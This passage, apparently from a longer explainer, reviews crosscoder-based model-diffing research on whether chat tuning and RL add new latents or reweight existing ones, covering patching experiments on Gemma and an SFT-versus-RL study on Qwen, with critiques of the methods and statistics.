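The formula printed in the paper leaves out the subtraction, but the paper's description of the experiment with all latents matches only the version that includes it. The two versions give nearly the same result for latents with almost no base decoder vector. For a latent that tuning merely strengthened, the printed version would add a second copy of what the base model already had.

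The distance between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the possible next tokens *v*:

$$D(S) = \sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p^{chat}(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "The" 0.1, while the unedited hybrid gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.51. If patching moves the hybrid to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04, so the patch has closed 91% of the gap. The gap in the probabilities themselves has closed by only 75%, since "I" has moved from 0.4 below its target to 0.1 below. Percentages of KL divergence are useful for comparing patches, but they don't measure how much behaviour a patch recovers in any everyday sense.

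#### All the latents against the error

Minder and colleagues ran the hybrid on 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the replies. They averaged the divergence over whole replies and, separately, over tokens 2 to 10 of each reply. The models differ most at the start of a reply, where the divergence was more than three times the whole-reply average.

Replacing all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over the nine early tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The researchers also tried the opposite edit, keeping the base model's latents and putting in the chat model's reconstruction error. This closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the latents did over whole replies, but it did more than twice as badly on the early tokens.

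Over whole replies, at least as much of the behavioural difference can be recovered from the error, which no latent describes, as from the entire dictionary. This limits any claim that tuning is mostly reweighting. The error may contain old concepts that the dictionary missed, new ones, or both, and counting latents cannot show which. The latents' role is clearer in the early tokens, where they carry most of the difference.

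The shares of the gap that the two edits close separately also add up to more than 100%. This can happen because the chat model's later layers don't respond in proportion to their input, and either edit alone may be enough to change a prediction. So if reweighted latents close 60% of the gap, it doesn't follow that new latents account for the other 40%.

The experiment also doesn't measure what tuning changed in the later layers, because even the unedited hybrid takes those layers from the chat model. If tuning repurposed a latent by changing how later layers respond to it, the experiment would not count any of that change.

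#### A small group of latents with a large effect

Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and patched in each half of that list separately. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, and the other half closed 6%.

The more chat-specific half contains 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, yet it closes nearly two thirds as much of the early gap as all 73,728 latents do. Most of Gemma's latents hardly changed, but its first few words depend heavily on a small group that did.

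At most 134 of the 1,588 latents have a relative norm above 0.9, so this isn't clear evidence for new latents. The others are weaker in the base model but still present, as strengthened old latents would be. Patching the 134 separately would show how much of the 50% comes from them. That result would still need a follow-up, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires on new text.

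Some of the 134 latents have clear meanings. One fires on requests for harmful instructions and another on false statements by the user. A third fires on questions about experiences and feelings, and responds more than three times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" When the researchers steered the chat model with the harmful-request latent on a question about how to make cheese, the model replied that it could not give instructions for doing so at home, citing safety among other reasons, and then described the process anyway. This example shows that the latent affects refusals, but it doesn't show that tuning created the effect, because the researchers didn't steer the base model.

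#### A few tokens between the turns

Much of the difference occurs on the template tokens, which mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens. Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's full vector on template tokens and the base model's vector everywhere else. This brought the hybrid at least as close to the chat model as using the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 latents did.

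Old concepts are hardest to separate from new ones at these positions. A base model had little reason to learn what the markers mean, so almost anything the chat model represents there is a change of firing context, a new concept, or both. One could rerun the experiment with speakers' names in plain text instead of the markers. If far fewer latents then looked chat-specific, many of those in the original experiment were probably older concepts that tuning had attached to the markers.

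### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in Qwen

The answer might also depend on the tuning method. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, published in April 2026, compares SFT with RL from the same starting point and concludes that SFT adds many specialised latents while RL mostly reweights shared ones.

The researchers trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote out solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers for the smaller models to imitate. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded only a correct final answer. They then tested the models on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and common sense. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, in percent correct:

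| Version | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| After SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| After RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |

Both kinds of training improved mathematics scores, but only RL also improved scores in the other subjects. The gains outside mathematics were much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where RL raised SciQ from 86.9 to 90.7 and slightly lowered CommonsenseQA, from 77.6 to 76.1. The base version of Qwen3-4B scored near chance on CommonsenseQA, which has five answer choices per question, so part of its large gain may come from learning to handle the question format.

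#### One crosscoder for three models

To compare the models' latents, the researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer, including one that covers the base, SFT and RL versions together. Each latent in it has one activation and three decoder vectors. Its attribution score for a model is that model's share of the total decoder length, for example

$$\mathrm{MAS}_i^{RL} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{RL}\rVert_1}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{base}\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{SFT}\rVert_1+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^{RL}\rVert_1}$$

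where the length is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A latent that is equally strong everywhere scores one third for each model, and one that only the RL model has scores 1 for RL.

Many latents scored high for the SFT model, but far fewer did for the RL model. Crosscoders for each pair of models showed the same pattern. Most latents were about equally strong in the base and tuned models, but SFT made a substantial number at least four times stronger and nearly eliminated a smaller group. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B when training started from the instruction-tuned version.

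These crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make a strengthened latent look new. If SFT strengthens existing latents a good deal and RL strengthens them only a little, the penalty could make SFT appear to create new latents while RL appears not to. There is good reason to expect larger changes from SFT here, because its learning rate was fifty times higher than RL's and because half of the crosscoders' training text consisted of worked solutions by another strong model, DeepSeek-R1, which resemble the solutions the SFT model had learned to imitate.

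Minder and colleagues found no tuned-only latents after extra RL in their BatchTopK comparisons. This fits the study's conclusion, but they found none after medical fine-tuning either. Retraining the three-model crosscoder with BatchTopK, on models that moved equally far from the base, would be a fairer test of whether SFT adds latents and RL does not.

#### Do RL's latents keep changing?

To track how latents develop during training, the study also trains a separate crosscoder on the base model paired with each of five checkpoints, then lists the 50 latents most specific to the tuned model. For SFT, the lists from different checkpoints overlap heavily. For RL, lists from consecutive checkpoints share almost no latents until late in training. The researchers infer that SFT fixes its latents early, while RL keeps reordering them.

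However, the same paper warns that latents with the same number need not correspond across separately trained crosscoders, as these were. The strong overlap for SFT suggests that the numbering stayed partly aligned, perhaps because the training runs started from the same weights. RL's low overlap could still be noise. If hardly any latent is clearly specific to the RL model, the top 50 are barely ahead of the next few hundred, and small differences between crosscoders will reshuffle the list. Training two crosscoders on the same RL checkpoint would show how much the list changes because of crosscoder training alone.

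#### Finding 50 latents and 16 latents

The researchers next looked for latents behind RL's gains outside mathematics. For each of five tasks, they collected the questions the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They took both models' activations at the last token of each question and encoded each activation using only that model's part of the crosscoder encoder. A latent's score was its average activation in the RL model minus its average in the base model.

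For each of five tasks, the researchers selected latents that scored at least 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected on all five. This left 50 latents for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the lists from different tasks overlapped by 80% or more, which the researchers take as evidence of a general mechanism.

Encoding each model separately allows a comparison that a crosscoder normally rules out, but the encoder was not trained to work that way. In the earlier example, the chemistry latent's encoder subtracts the base model's value from the tuned model's. On a recipe, both values are 2, so the full encoder gives 2 − 2 = 0 and the latent does not activate. When the models are encoded separately, the tuned model gives 2 and the base model gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The latent then gets a score of 2 on text where the two models are identical, so the selection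 can pick latents that did not change on these questions.

The overlap between tasks may also have a simple explanation. All the tasks use multiple-choice questions, and all the readings come from the last token before the answer. A latent that activates whenever the model is about to answer would pass on every task. The researchers could have tested this by scoring the same latents on questions that both models got right. If the scores were just as high there, the latents would have no special connection with RL's gains.

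#### Zeroing and amplifying them

To test the latents' effects, the researchers set them to zero in the RL models and to 3.0 in the base models. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the questions that only the RL model had answered correctly. The researchers did not use LogiQA or PIQA to choose the latents.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, zeroed after RL | Qwen3-4B, amplified in base | Qwen2.5-7B, zeroed after RL | Qwen2.5-7B, amplified in base |
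|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

If the gains from amplification are real, they are evidence for reweighting, because the base model's later layers must already be able to use these directions. The researchers draw that conclusion and suggest that the base model contains the necessary knowledge but does not activate it.

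The choice of questions makes the numbers hard to interpret. The RL model starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. OpenBookQA has four answers per question, so a base model that started guessing after an intervention would get 25% of these questions right, or 33% if it picked at random among the three answers it had not chosen before. The gains were 36.3 and 12.5 points on OpenBookQA, and 23.3 and 24.0 on LogiQA, which also has four answers. PIQA has only two answers, so guessing would add 50 points, more than amplification did in either model.

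Some gains are well above these levels, notably the 55.6 points on SciQ in Qwen2.5-7B, so guessing may not explain everything. But questions on which two versions of a model disagree are also likely to be close calls, where a small push in any direction can change the answer.

The paper reports no baseline using random latents. A researcher could create one by zeroing 50 other latents that are just as active at the last token, amplifying another 50 to the same value, and comparing the changes in accuracy. Reporting accuracy on *all* the questions would also help distinguish a real improvement, which would raise the base model's total score, from a disturbance, which would break about as many correct answers as it fixed.

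The SFT and RL versions were both trained on mathematics problems. Neither learned to hold a conversation, refuse a request or describe itself as an assistant. The study's contrast between SFT and RL may therefore not hold for chat tuning, which teaches all of these.

### Earlier evidence from circuits

The idea that tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has is older than crosscoders. Much of the early evidence concerns circuits, which are groups of attention heads and neurons that carry out a task together. Minder and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 in their review of this work. Jain and others found that fine-tuning reweights a model's components. Prakash and others found that fine-tuning enhances existing circuits for entity tracking, which means keeping track of the things a text mentions. Wu and others found that instruction tuning strengthens instruction following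 while preserving pretraining knowledge.

When Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders for comparing models in October 2024, they cited some results suggesting that tuned models use mechanisms similar to those of their base models, and others suggesting that tuning masks abilities in a way that is easy to reverse. These results gave them hope that tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model unchanged.

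The circuit studies have an advantage over latent counts because they examine the parts of a network that perform a particular task. But comparing a circuit before and after tuning requires a task that the base model can already perform to some degree, and such tasks are the most likely to show reuse. Minder and colleagues add that much of the earlier work studied narrow changes or toy models, and that its methods may not scale to the tuning of large models.

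Several older studies in the same review found that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's upper layers and leaves the lower ones largely intact. The crosscoders for Claude, Gemma and Qwen all use activations from a middle layer. If chat tuning follows the same pattern, these crosscoders would underestimate how much it changes, and none of their counts would include the latents it adds in later layers.
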